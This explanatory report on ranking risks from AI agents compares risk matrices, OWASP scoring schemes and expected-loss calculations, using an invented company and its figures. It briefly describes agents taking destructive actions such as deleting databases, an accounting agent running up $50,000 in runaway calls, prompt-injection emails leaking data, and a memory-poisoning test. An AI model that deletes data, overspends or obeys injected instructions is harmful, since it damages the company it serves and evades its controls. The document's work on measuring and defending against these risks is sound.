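Few public incidents have a reported dollar cost, but one of Mandiant's cases does. Help Net Security reports that a company's accounting agent got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to an online service in less than an hour. The loop ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions in progress.

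This is a clear example of threat D (runaway spending), and the bill alone puts it in the moderate band. The full loss was probably higher, because the $50,000 doesn't include the disrupted transactions. Detection time made a large difference because the charges grew by more than $800 a minute. If the loop had run at that speed for eight hours overnight, it would have cost at least $400,000 and moved the incident into the serious band.

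### Heavy tails

A distribution of losses has a heavy tail when a few very large losses account for much of the total. Suppose that, out of every 100 incidents of some threat, 99 cost $10,000 each and one costs $5 million. The average loss is

(99 × $10,000 + $5,000,000) / 100 = $59,900

No single incident costs anything like $59,900. The typical loss is $10,000, and the one large loss accounts for 83% of the money.

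Suppose a company has records of 20 such incidents. If each had a 1% chance of being the large one, the chance that the records contain no large loss is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The company would then estimate the average loss at $10,000, a sixth of its true value. If the records contained one large loss, the estimate would be $259,500, more than four times too high. No set of 20 incidents can give an average close to the true one. The company would need about 300 incidents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one large loss.

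Bills for cloud and AI services vary at least this widely. The forgotten database cost $2,400 and the accounting agent $50,000. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports on criminals who use stolen credentials to run AI models at their victims' expense. One attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. The company would not count this under threat D, because its own agent did not run up the bill, but the case shows how large a bill can get before anyone closes the account.

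A future loss could also exceed the largest one so far. Trout and colleagues think the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe, and they contrast a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025. But a few striking cases are weak evidence of a trend. Even if the risk per incident stays the same, the largest loss on record tends to grow as incidents accumulate. In the example above, the chance of having seen a $5 million loss rises from 18% after 20 incidents to 63% after 100. Whether or not incidents are becoming more severe, a company that expects to use its agents more should plan for a loss larger than any in its record.

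### An average or a bad case

An average is the better rating when the company has many past losses to learn from and could absorb any one of them. Over several years, good and bad outcomes will partly offset each other, and the average will be roughly what the threat costs. An average may suit Threat D if something limits the size of any single bill.

A bad but credible case is a better basis for the rating than the average when one incident could injure someone or bankrupt the company, since the company may not survive long enough for the average to matter. The company should also use such a case when its record is too short to contain the large losses. For threat A (leaks through prompt injection), the case might be an email that extracts the whole customer list. For threat B, it might be a deleted database whose backups don't work.

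To keep such cases credible, the team should write down each step, check it against the agent's current permissions, and cite a similar incident elsewhere or a test in which the step worked. The $1 million in stolen AI services would be an unrealistic bad case for a company whose provider cuts it off at $30,000. A budget limit that relies on day-old billing data is weaker protection, because the agent can spend far more before the limit takes effect.

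The bad case needs its own likelihood because most incidents of the same threat will be milder. If the company assumed that every deletion permanently destroyed a database, it would greatly overstate threat B. It can list the average and the bad case side by side, for example "average $60,000; bad case: no working backup".

### What the four threats cost

The firms in the invented pool also share what each reported incident cost them. The average reported loss is $500,000 for threat A, $60,000 for B, $300,000 for C and $10,000 for D. The company uses these averages because it has too few losses of its own to make better estimates.

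The average for threat D is more reliable than the average for threat A because it comes from 40 incidents rather than two. If a third firm reported a leak that cost $5 million, the average for A would rise from $500,000 to $2 million. The company should therefore estimate a bad-case cost for threat A as well as an average.

### Unreported incidents may cost less

All four averages leave out unreported incidents, which probably cost less. A leak of 50,000 customer records is likely to lead to legal notices and complaints, while a leak of one old invoice may go unreported. The GitHub reports probably over-represent severe failures for a similar reason.

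This matters because the company has already corrected the pool's leak count from the two reported to an estimated 20. If all 20 cost $500,000 each, the pool's total loss would be $10 million. But if an unreported leak costs a tenth as much as a reported one, the two reported leaks cost $1 million in total and the other 18 cost $50,000 each, or $900,000. The total would then be $1.9 million, an average of $95,000 per leak.

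In general, if L is the average reported loss, p is the reporting probability and r is the cost of an unreported incident as a fraction of a reported one, the average over all incidents is

L × (p + (1 − p) × r)

The table applies this to all four threats with r = 0.1 and the reporting probabilities the company assumed earlier. All the figures are invented.

| Threat | Average reported loss | Band | Reporting probability | Average over all incidents | Band |
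|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaks through prompt injection | $500,000 | Serious | 0.1 | $95,000 | Moderate |
| B: destructive action | $60,000 | Moderate | 0.6 | $38,400 | Moderate |
| C: malicious tool or package | $300,000 | Serious | 0.3 | $111,000 | Moderate |
| D: runaway spending | $10,000 | Minor | 0.8 | $8,200 | Minor |

Judged by cost alone, threats A and C both drop a band and swap order. Among reported incidents, a leak costs more on average than a malicious package. Across all incidents it costs less, because firms report a smaller share of leaks and the many unreported ones lower the average. This reversal depends on r, and occurs only if unreported incidents cost less than a sixth as much as reported ones.

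The choice of r has little effect on threat D, whose average stays between $8,000 and $10,000 whether unreported incidents cost nothing or as much as reported ones. Under the same assumptions, the average for threat A ranges from $50,000 to $500,000. Unreported leaks could even cost more than reported ones, since an unnoticed leak can continue for months and a firm may be keeping quiet about its worst failure. If they cost twice as much, the average for threat A would be $950,000.

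The pool could ask its outside auditor to estimate what each unreported incident cost, and use those estimates instead of this guess. Even a dozen estimates would show whether a tenth is roughly right for ordinary leaks, but they would probably miss a rare and very expensive one.

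## Combining likelihood and severity into a ranking

The company has now estimated how many incidents to expect from each threat in a year and what an average incident would cost. To decide which threat to deal with first, it has to combine these estimates. It could place the threats in a risk matrix, multiply several ratings into a score, or calculate an expected annual loss in dollars. The three methods can rank the same four threats differently.

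### Three threats with the same score

Suppose the company uses a matrix with three frequency bands and three loss bands, both numbered 1 to 3. Medium frequency means 0.1 to 0.5 incidents a year, and medium loss means $50,000 to $250,000 per incident. A threat's score is its frequency band multiplied by its loss band. The table uses the invented incident counts, corrected for under-reporting, and the average losses from reported incidents.

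| Threat | Expected incidents a year | Average loss | Bands | Score | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaks through prompt injection | 0.4 | $500,000 | 2 × 3 | 6 | $200,000 |
| B: destructive action | 0.8 | $60,000 | 3 × 2 | 6 | $48,000 |
| C: malicious tool or package | 0.4 | $300,000 | 2 × 3 | 6 | $120,000 |
| D: runaway spending | 1.0 | $10,000 | 3 × 1 | 3 | $10,000 |

Expected annual loss is the expected number of incidents per year multiplied by the average loss per incident. By that measure, leaks cost the company more than four times as much as destructive actions, yet both score 6. The matrix correctly ranks D last, but it cannot rank A, B and C against each other.

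The tie depends on where the company set its cut-offs. If high frequency began at 0.35 incidents a year instead of 0.5, A and C would score 9 and B would stay at 6. If high loss began at $350,000, C would drop to 4. The threats themselves would be the same in either case, and the company has no strong reason to prefer one set of cut-offs to another.

### Cox's criticisms

Ties are one of several mathematical faults in risk matrices that Louis Anthony Cox identified in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. He also noted that few researchers had tested whether matrices improve decisions.

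A matrix can also rank a small risk above a larger one. The company's matrix would do this with the following three invented threats.

| Expected incidents a year | Average loss | Score | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $60,000 | 3 × 2 = 6 | $36,000 |
| 0.45 | $200,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | $90,000 |
| 0.12 | $260,000 | 2 × 3 = 6 | $31,200 |

The costliest threat gets the lowest score because it falls just short of the top band on both measures. Picking a threat at random would find the costliest one a third of the time, but following the matrix never would. Cox warns that matrices can be "worse than useless" in this way when frequent threats tend to cost little per incident and rare ones a lot. The company's threats fit this pattern, since D is the most frequent and costs the least per incident. Such errors also occur in real matrices. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal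 Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks that a US military standard ranks in the wrong order.

A risk matrix can reliably rank some pairs of threats. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's work on when a matrix agrees with a numerical ranking. In the company's matrix, a threat that scores 6 or 9 must cost at least $25,000 a year, and one that scores 1 or 2 can't cost more than that. But a score of 3 barely narrows the range of possible costs, because the top bands have no upper limit. If the company's agents ran up a $10,000 bill 100 times a year, threat D would cost $1 million a year and still score 3. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* also objects that ratings can hide a risk many times larger than the rest.

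Cox also argues that nobody can choose a severity band objectively when the consequences of an incident are uncertain, and that two users may rate the same risks in opposite ways. For example, an employee who thinks of the recorded leaks might rate the loss from threat A as high, which puts A level with B. A colleague who thinks of the many small, unreported leaks might rate the loss as medium, which puts A below B.

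### The case for a quick sort

Matrices remain popular partly because they are easy to use in a meeting. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues that they prompt discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. They also keep a workshop on track and present a lot of information in a small space. *A Cautionary Note* reports, but rejects, a related argument that decision-makers are more likely to rate risks in words during a crisis because doing so is simpler and takes less data.

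Talbot accepts most of the critics' findings but objects to how they tested matrices. He compares their work to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't show how people use the drug. He thinks that studying a poorly defined matrix apart from the information people put into it shows little about results in practice.

This defence is reasonable for a team that has no figures, such as one that rates likelihood with the lookup tables of Van hamme and colleagues. Such a team can use a matrix to set aside the obviously minor threats and argue about the rest. The defence is weak for the invented company, because it already has estimates of $500,000 and $300,000 and would be replacing both with a score of 3.

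A matrix is also a poor way to track progress. Pickering and Cowley write in *Risk matrices* that people use matrices to rate a threat again after adding a control, to show what the control has achieved. If a control cut destructive actions from 0.8 to 0.51 a year, it would save the company $17,400 a year, but threat B would still score 6. A further cut to 0.49 would save only another $1,200 a year but would lower the score to 4.

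### Multiplying three ratings

Some teams add more factors to break ties. In August 2025, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, assessed an agent that monitors a computer network. They rated the probability, impact and exploitability of ten threats from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and multiplied the three ratings:

R = P × I × E

Exploitability is how easily an attacker could carry out the threat. The ratings are based on judgement, not incident counts. Even with a third factor, the ten threats share only four scores: 27 (one threat), 18 (three), 12 (four) and 9 (two). Impact barely affected the ranking because nine of the ten threats were rated 3 for it.

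One doubtful rating can move a threat from the bottom of such a list to the top. Zambare and colleagues rated poisoning the agent's stored knowledge as hard to exploit, giving it 1 for exploitability and a score of 3 × 3 × 1 = 9, tied for the lowest. They then tested this attack by adding 20 false entries to the agent's history file. The agent collected far more data than it needed, which slowed its detection of real attacks, and they concluded that an attacker could do serious harm with little effort. If they had raised exploitability to 3 after the test, the score would have been 27, tied for the highest.

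The formula also partly counts the same thing twice, because an attack that is easy to carry out is usually more likely. It also undervalues accidents, which need no attacker. Suppose the invented company keeps its matrix bands and rates exploitability as 3 for threat A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 2 for D. The scores are 18, 6, 12 and 6. These scores break the tie between A, B and C in the same order as their expected annual losses, but only because B involves no attacker. Destructive actions now tie with runaway spending, although they cost nearly five times as much.

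Other scores are weighted sums of the ratings. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cautions that both the ratings and the weights can be highly subjective. If the company gave the loss band a weight of 70% and the frequency band 30%, threat A would score 2.7 and B 2.3. Swapping the weights would give A 2.3 and B 2.7.

### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is more detailed and rates weaknesses in agents from 0 to 10. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. According to the security company Spektion, AIVSS was still at that version in mid-2026.

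The assessor starts with the weakness's score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for software weaknesses. The assessor then rates the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten "amplification factors".

| Factor | What earns a full point |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent acts in live or critical systems without human approval |
| Tools | It has broad, powerful tools |
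| Language | Ordinary-language prompts directly drive its plans and tool use |
| Context | Many signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | The same input can lead to very different actions |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it took an action |
| Persistence | It keeps a long-term memory between sessions |
| Identity | It can take on other roles or permissions as it runs |
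| Multi-agent | It coordinates with other agents in complex ways |
| Self-modification | It can change its own tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The factors determine how much to add to the CVSS score:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if someone has shown a working attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing controls, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

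In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the agent's factors add up to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which brings the total to 7.1, in the "high" band (7.0 to 8.9). OWASP advises the owner of such an agent to restrict what it can do, since fixing the technical flaw alone would barely lower the risk.

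OWASP cautions that these scores are ordinal. They give an order, but the step from 9 to 10 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 5 to 6. Users should not average scores and should treat all scores within a band as equal. Seven of OWASP's ten worked examples fall in the "critical" band (9.0 and up), so they are tied under this rule.

The formula causes much of this crowding. With no mitigation, the uplift moves every score part of the way towards 10. For an agent with 6.5 points and a threat multiplier of 0.97, it closes 63% of the gap to 10, which also shrinks the difference between any two weaknesses in that agent by 63%. Across the ten examples, CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, while the final scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0.

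Only one pair of weaknesses in OWASP's examples changes places after the uplift, and both are critical, although OWASP states that the uplift can greatly change the order. Experts ranked the risks quite differently. In December 2025, contributors to the project placed goal manipulation among the three most severe risks, although the goal-shifting example has the lowest score of the ten. The comparison is loose because the contributors judged a whole category, while the score applies to one case.

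For the invented company, the main drawback of AIVSS is that it barely measures frequency. The threat multiplier records whether an attack exists, so a weakness that attackers exploit once a year gets the same multiplier as one they exploit every day. Threats B and D can also occur without any software weakness to score. Strong controls can lower a score by no more than a third, however many incidents they prevent, so a weakness that scores 9.9 without controls still scores 6.6 with the best ones. OWASP calls this limit provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their controls work.

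The company could use AIVSS to compare weaknesses that might lead to threats A and C, but not to rank all four threats.

### Scores for whole agents

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) rates agents instead of threats. Its 2026 edition scored 100 agents on how easily an attacker could take them over, how much damage they could do if taken over, and how good their defences are, according to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*. The scores are based on public evidence, such as vendors' documents and known weaknesses, and apply to each product's default settings, according to Adversa AI's *Attack Surface × Blast Radius × Defense Controls*. They measure exposure and defences, not how often incidents occur or how much harm they cause. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) also scores agents, but does so by attacking them in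 tests.

Much of AIRQ's evidence on defences is thin, since only 17% of the credits it gave for them were independently verified. Adversa AI's *Authors & Contributors* shows that the leading researchers work for Adversa AI, a security vendor, although Help Net Security calls the researchers independent. A buyer could still use AIRQ to compare two coding agents and draw up questions for their makers, but it doesn't show whether the invented company should worry more about leaks or about deleted databases.

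### Expected annual loss

Expected annual loss avoids the main faults of these scores because it keeps the original numbers. It has a unit, dollars a year, so $200,000 really is four times $50,000. The company can add up the losses from its four threats, which would be meaningless with matrix scores, and compare them with losses from fire or fraud. Kovrr's *what to require before trusting an agent risk figure* argues that a score out of ten, however rigorous, gives a board no basis for choosing between work on agents and other uses of the same budget. The point is sound, although Kovrr has an interest in this conclusion because it sells estimates of risk in money.

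The method's results look more certain than they are. The company has three defensible sets of inputs, and each produces a different ranking. The first column below uses the pool's raw counts. The second corrects the counts for unreported incidents and assumes these cost as much as reported ones. The third makes the same correction but assumes they cost a tenth as much. All the figures are invented.

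| Threat | Raw counts | Corrected counts, equal losses | Corrected counts, cheaper unreported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaks through prompt injection | $20,000 (3rd) | $200,000 (1st) | $38,000 (2nd) |
| B: destructive action | $28,800 (2nd) | $48,000 (3rd) | $30,700 (3rd) |
| C: malicious tool or package | $36,000 (1st) | $120,000 (2nd) | $44,400 (1st) |
| D: runaway spending | $8,000 (4th) | $10,000 (4th) | $8,200 (4th) |

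Threat A moves the most, from third place to first, because firms report so few leaks. Using a matrix would not avoid this problem. With the inputs in the third column, A and C would tie at 4 and B and D would tie at 3, even though B costs nearly four times as much as D.

A single formula connects the three columns. If E is the annual loss from raw counts, p the reporting probability, and r the cost of an unreported incident as a fraction of a reported one, then

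expected annual loss = E × (1 + r × (1 − p) / p)

The term (1 − p) / p is the number of unreported incidents for each reported one, which is nine for threat A. Setting r = 0 gives the first column, so a company that relies on raw counts in effect assumes that unreported incidents cause no harm. The second column uses r = 1 and the third uses r = 0.1.

Threat A's rank depends on the severity of an unreported incident as a share of the severity of a reported one. A is third if that share is below about 5.5%, second if it is between 5.5% and a sixth, and first if it is above a sixth. Threat C always ranks above B, and D is always last.

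### Publishing the ranking

The team could publish the ranking as a range of losses and ranks, together with the evidence that would change them.

| Threat | Expected annual loss | Rank | What could change the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: malicious tool or package | $36,000 to $120,000 | 1 or 2 | Better evidence about leaks |
| A: leaks through prompt injection | $20,000 to $200,000 | 1 to 3 | What unreported leaks cost, and how many there are |
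| B: destructive action | $29,000 to $48,000 | 2 or 3 | Better evidence about leaks |
| D: runaway spending | $8,000 to $10,000 | 4 | An average bill of more than $25,000 instead of $10,000 |

These ranges cover only the three sets of inputs. They leave out chance variation in the pool's small counts, which matters most for A because it has only two reported incidents. The team can estimate its effect with the gamma distributions it used for likelihood. With losses and reporting probabilities held fixed, the chance that leaks cost more per year than malicious packages is about 24% with raw counts, 76% with corrected counts and equal losses, and 45% with cheaper unreported incidents. The last figure is close to even, so the team shouldn't present C's lead over A in that column as a finding.

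The assumed reporting probabilities are also uncertain. If unreported incidents cost a tenth as much as reported ones, A overtakes C when firms report fewer than about 8% of leaks. The company's test with dummy files puts the reporting probability for leaks between about 4% and 20%, even if the other assumption behind that estimate is right. Because 8% is well inside that range, we can't tell from the test which threat ranks first. A larger test would narrow the range.

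The published table should also include the bad case for each threat. If one very large leak could bankrupt the company, the company may reasonably rank A first regardless of the averages, provided it states that the bad case is the reason.

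## Weighing incident counts against expert judgement

The invented company's figures are not enough to decide whether threat A (leaks through prompt injection) or threat C (malicious tools and packages) should come first. Experienced security staff will have an opinion, and the company must decide how much weight to give it. OWASP faced the same question with its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). The August 2026 edition was the first to combine a vote with incident data, weighting the vote at 75% and the data at 25%.

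### How OWASP built the list

Lambros and Wilson (2026) describe the method in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Both lead the project behind the list, but they call their paper an exploratory analysis, not an official release.

The group started with 20 candidate risks. Ten came from the 2025 list, six were new, and four were narrower risks that the group merged into one of the ten. The group left all six new candidates off the published list, even though voters had ranked one of them fourth. The 2026 list therefore has the same ten categories as the 2025 list, apart from changes in name and scope.

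OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with developing the list, but only about 29 practitioners voted in the survey. They scored each candidate's importance, and the project took the median rank.

The project collected 7,714 records and could classify 6,639 of them. Of those, 6,297 (95%) came from CVE, GHSA and OSV, three databases of software weaknesses. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, the repository of AI incidents and controversies. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) calls them all "real incidents", but many of the weaknesses may never have harmed anyone.

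The classifier combined votes from three language models on which of the 20 risks each record described. People then checked 323 of the labels, and a reviewer judged 1,200 records to see what the models had missed. Precision, the share of a category's labels that were correct, ranged from 93% for prompt injection to 13% for weaknesses in vector databases, which AI systems use to look up text by meaning. The models marked 2,394 records as outside all 20 categories, for example because they concerned a biased hiring tool. Lambros and Wilson later state that the 2026 classifier never marks a record as out of scope, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

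**The correction.** A statistical model then adjusted each category's count for wrong labels and missed cases. In its simplest form, the adjustment is

corrected count = labelled count × precision / recall

where recall is the share of true cases that the classifier found. If 100 records carry a label, with 90% precision and 60% recall, the corrected count is 150. The adjustment is weakest for the AIAAIC records. Nobody measured precision there, so the model started from an average of 50%. For 16 of the 20 risks nobody measured recall either, and the model assumed about 1%. Under the simple formula, those two assumptions would turn one news story into 50 incidents.

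The project put the vote ranks and the corrected incident rates on a common scale, which shows how far each risk lies above or below the average. It then added the two scores, with a weight of 0.75 for the vote and 0.25 for the incidents. It repeated the calculation 16,000 times with different plausible values to see how much each risk's position varied. It could not estimate recall for three risks, so it used only the vote for those.

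| Risk | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 | Closest threat at the invented company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways | 1 | 1 | A |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaching the wrong people | 2 | 2 | A |
| Excessive agency | Too many tools, permissions or too much freedom to act | 6 | 3 | B |
| Supply chain | Compromised models, packages or data from outside | 3 | 4 | C |
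| Data and model poisoning (vote only) | Tampering with what a model learns from | 4 | 5 | None |
| Unbounded consumption (vote only) | Uncontrolled use of computing and money | 10 | 6 | D |
| Misinformation | False output that people or software act on | 9 | 7 | None |
| Hidden context exposure | Leaks of the model's hidden instructions | 7 | 8 | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (vote only) | Attacks on the stores a system searches for text | 8 | 9 | None |
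| Improper output handling | Software that runs or displays output unchecked | 5 | 10 | None |

The analysis does not support the exact positions in the ranking. Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure swap places if one blends simple ranks instead of scores, so Lambros and Wilson treat them as joint leaders. They also leave the last four unordered because the 16,000 runs do not separate them.

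### Where the vote and the record disagreed

The two rankings agreed only weakly. Lambros and Wilson found a Cohen's kappa of 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so chance alone could explain the agreement. The table shows the five largest gaps, with ranks out of 20 and 90% intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Rank in the vote | Rank in the corrected record |
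|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploitation of tool connections | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponised use of LLMs | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on raw counts. After correction, its median rank was still 12th, but the interval extends up to fourth, so the data do not firmly place it outside the top ten. The two risks in the next rows are new, and Lambros and Wilson think that public records do not yet reflect them. That is plausible, since an attack nobody used two years ago has had little time to enter a database.

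Lambros and Wilson attribute the high count for misinformation largely to AIAAIC stories about deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. According to the official list, as quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a wrong answer can now trigger a wrong action in connected software, and this happens more often than voters assume. But a faked video of a politician is no evidence that a company's agent will act on a false answer, so the high rank for misinformation may not mean that practitioners have overlooked this risk. The same video could also count as weaponised use, and even human reviewers struggled to tell the categories apart.

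An executive at the security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement, says the vote and the incident record agreed most clearly on excessive agency, the category closest to threat B (destructive action). Lambros and Wilson instead name sensitive information disclosure as the risk near the top of both rankings. Either agreement is weaker evidence than it appears if voters had already read about the incidents in the databases.

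Lambros and Wilson also call the expert ranking robust, because using four other classifiers did not change the result. That tests how the records were sorted, not whether the 29 voters were right. Three of the four classifiers were the language models that had originally labelled the records.

### Do strong defences hide prompt injection?

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". Security teams work so hard to block these attacks that few successful ones reach a public database, and the count therefore understates the danger.

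In an invented example, the company's pool reported two leaks under threat A. Perhaps 200 malicious emails reached the firms' assistants and filters stopped 198 of them, or perhaps only four arrived and filters stopped two. The record is the same either way, but if the filters failed and every email succeeded, there would be 200 leaks in the first case and four in the second. In the first case, the inherent risk (without filters) is very high and the residual risk (with filters) is low. Voters who rank prompt injection first may be thinking of inherent risk, while the record reflects residual risk, so both rankings could be right.

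However, a low count could have other causes:

- **Attacks are rare.** Criminals may find it easier to steal a password than to write instructions for an agent.
- **Attacks go undetected.** Victims may simply not notice a leak.
- **Records list the consequence.** DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes an OWASP diagram that treats prompt injection as an entry point and data leaks as an impact. Each record received only one label, so a leak caused by an injection could count as sensitive information disclosure. Lambros and Wilson found a similar overlap with hidden context exposure, because attackers often extract a model's hidden instructions to write a better injection.

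The sources of the data make the third explanation more likely and OWASP's own explanation less likely. Databases of weaknesses supplied 95% of the classified records, and a filter that blocks an email at a bank does not stop a researcher from reporting a weakness in the product. These databases describe faults in code, so if a prompt leads a model to run harmful code, the entry may describe only the code fault that allowed it.

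Other risks also attract heavy spending but still appear in the record. Companies have protected confidential data for decades, yet its disclosure ranks near the top. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are getting better at detecting them. His view fits the defence effect only if most of the protection comes from outside the model, such as from limits on what a fooled agent can do.

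OWASP has not tested these explanations against each other, but a company or a pool of firms could.

| Explanation | Blocked attempts | Decoy assistant with no defences | Weakly defended firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | Many | Attackers often try it and succeed | Many more leaks than at well-defended firms |
| Rare attacks | Few | Attackers seldom try it | Few leaks, even after an audit |
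| Undetected attacks | Few, because the filters miss them too | Complete logs reveal attacks that ordinary monitoring would miss | Few reported leaks, but an audit finds more |
| Filed under the consequence | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Leaks appear in the record under another name |

A decoy assistant is a working system that holds only false data and logs everything it receives. It would attract attackers who try many targets at random, but perhaps not one who wants a particular company's customer list. Counts of blocked attempts can include harmless messages that the filters stopped by mistake, so someone has to check a sample. Firms with weak defences often also have weak monitoring, so their leak counts need an audit before anyone compares them with other firms'.

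The last explanation is the easiest to test, by rereading a sample of the disclosure records and noting each incident's entry point and consequence separately. If a third of the sampled incidents began with an injection, OWASP could explain much of the gap without a defence effect.

Without such tests, people can use the defence effect to explain away any low incident count. A vendor could argue that its product has held back a serious threat, even if nobody has ever attempted the attack.

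### What a 75% weight does

A simplified version of the blend, which averages ranks instead of scores, shows the effect of the weights. Suppose one risk is 1st in the vote and 12th in the record, and another is 9th in the vote and 2nd in the record. A lower score means a higher place:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75

0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25

The first risk leads comfortably, although the second ranked ten places higher in the incident record. With equal weights, the second risk would lead with a score of 5.5 against 6.5, since lower scores rank higher. It leads whenever the vote's weight is below about 56%, so the choice of weights alone can decide the order.

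OWASP's leaders defend giving incident data a quarter of the weight by saying that the list is a product of consensus, and that one noisy year of data should not overturn practitioners' judgement. A quarter is still enough to move a risk when the expert vote and the incident record differ sharply. A fixed weight is also easy to explain, and a team that sets it in advance cannot adjust it later to get the ranking it wanted. Its main advantage is that it limits the damage from unknown errors. If a database systematically misses one kind of attack, the mistake affects only a quarter of the score.

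The drawback is that the weight doesn't depend on the quality of the evidence. OWASP ranked three risks by vote alone and gave the record a 25% weight for the rest, whether it covered them well or barely at all. Next year's record would still get 25% if it were ten times as large. The blend also combines different quantities. Voters scored importance, which includes severity, but the record counts only frequency, so a thousand trivial faults would raise a risk's score more than ten disasters would.

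### Letting the evidence set the weight

A company that knows its exposure can give incident counts more weight as evidence accumulates. The experts supply a starting estimate of the incident rate, and the team updates it with the counts, using the gamma method already used for likelihood. The team must also decide how many tasks' worth of evidence the experts' estimate represents.

Suppose the company's experts expect 4 leaks per million tasks, and the team treats their opinion as equal to one million fully observed tasks. The pool reported two leaks in 20 million tasks. With a reporting probability of 0.1, this is equivalent to observing every leak in 2 million tasks, which gives 1 leak per million. The combined estimate is

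(4 + 2) / (1 + 2) = 2 leaks per million tasks

The experts get a third of the weight because their judgement counts as one million tasks of evidence out of a total of three million. If they had a fixed weight of 75%, the estimate would be 3.25. If the record grew to 60 million tasks with six reported leaks, the combined estimate would fall to about 1.4, while the fixed-weight estimate would stay at 3.25.

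If the experts' opinion is worth b million tasks, the pool covers t million, and firms report a share p of incidents, the experts' weight is b / (b + pt). The table applies this formula to the four invented threats with b = 1.

| Threat | Reporting probability | Experts' weight with 20 million tasks | Experts' weight with 60 million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaks through prompt injection | 0.1 | 33% | 14% |
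| B: destructive action | 0.6 | 8% | 3% |
| C: malicious tool or package | 0.3 | 14% | 5% |
| D: runaway spending | 0.8 | 6% | 2% |

Expert opinion matters most for leaks and least for runaway spending. To give it 75% of the weight for every threat, the team would have to count it as equal to evidence from 6 million tasks for leaks and 48 million for runaway spending. It's hard to see why the experts would know eight times as much about runaway spending as about leaks.

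If the rate were 2 leaks per million tasks instead of 1, the company would expect 0.8 leaks a year instead of 0.4. If the estimate for threat C stayed the same, threat A would rank first whether unreported incidents cost as much as reported ones or a tenth as much. The experts' opinion would have broken the near-tie, so the team should publish that opinion alongside the ranking.

Unlike a vote, this method requires the experts to estimate a frequency. They should do so before seeing the pool's counts, or the same incidents will influence the result twice. The method also offers less protection against a biased record. If the true reporting probability for leaks is 0.02 and the team uses 0.1, each additional year of data will make the team more confident in a rate that is five times too low. The team can repeat the calculation with several reporting probabilities to see how much the result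 changes.

OWASP could not have used the method as it stands. The OWASP experts scored importance instead of frequency, and databases of software weaknesses do not record how many tasks the affected systems completed.

### A separate list for agents

The 2026 list covers models used as one component of an application. According to Help Net Security, the project's leaders refer readers to the separate OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications once a model can call tools, keep a memory between sessions and trigger further actions. That list fits the invented company better, but it has less incident evidence behind it. OWASP published it in December 2025, eight months before first giving incident data a formal weight in the LLM list, so the order of the agentic list rests on expert judgement.

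Lambros and Wilson checked their classifier against 46 of the incidents the agentic group had collected. The labels matched for only about 12 of them (26%). They present this as modest support for their results, but it could equally mean that categories designed for LLM applications fit agents poorly. In that case, the LLM list is a weak guide to the company's four threats.

The company can still compare the LLM list with its own ranking. OWASP's order corresponds to A, B, C, D, while the company's figures put C and A close together at the top, then B, then D. The rankings may differ on B and C without either being wrong, because excessive agency is a broader category than threat B. The team can use this difference to ask its own experts whether they expect destructive actions to become more frequent or more costly than the pool's 24 cases suggest. Both rankings put D last among the four,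 but this agreement adds little evidence from incidents elsewhere, since OWASP ranked unbounded consumption by the vote alone.

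## Choosing controls that are worth their cost in lost work

The invented company now has an estimate of what each threat costs in a year, but it spends its money on controls. An expensive control against the costliest threat can be a worse buy than a cheap one against a minor threat. For each control, the company can calculate

net gain = loss avoided − running cost − lost work

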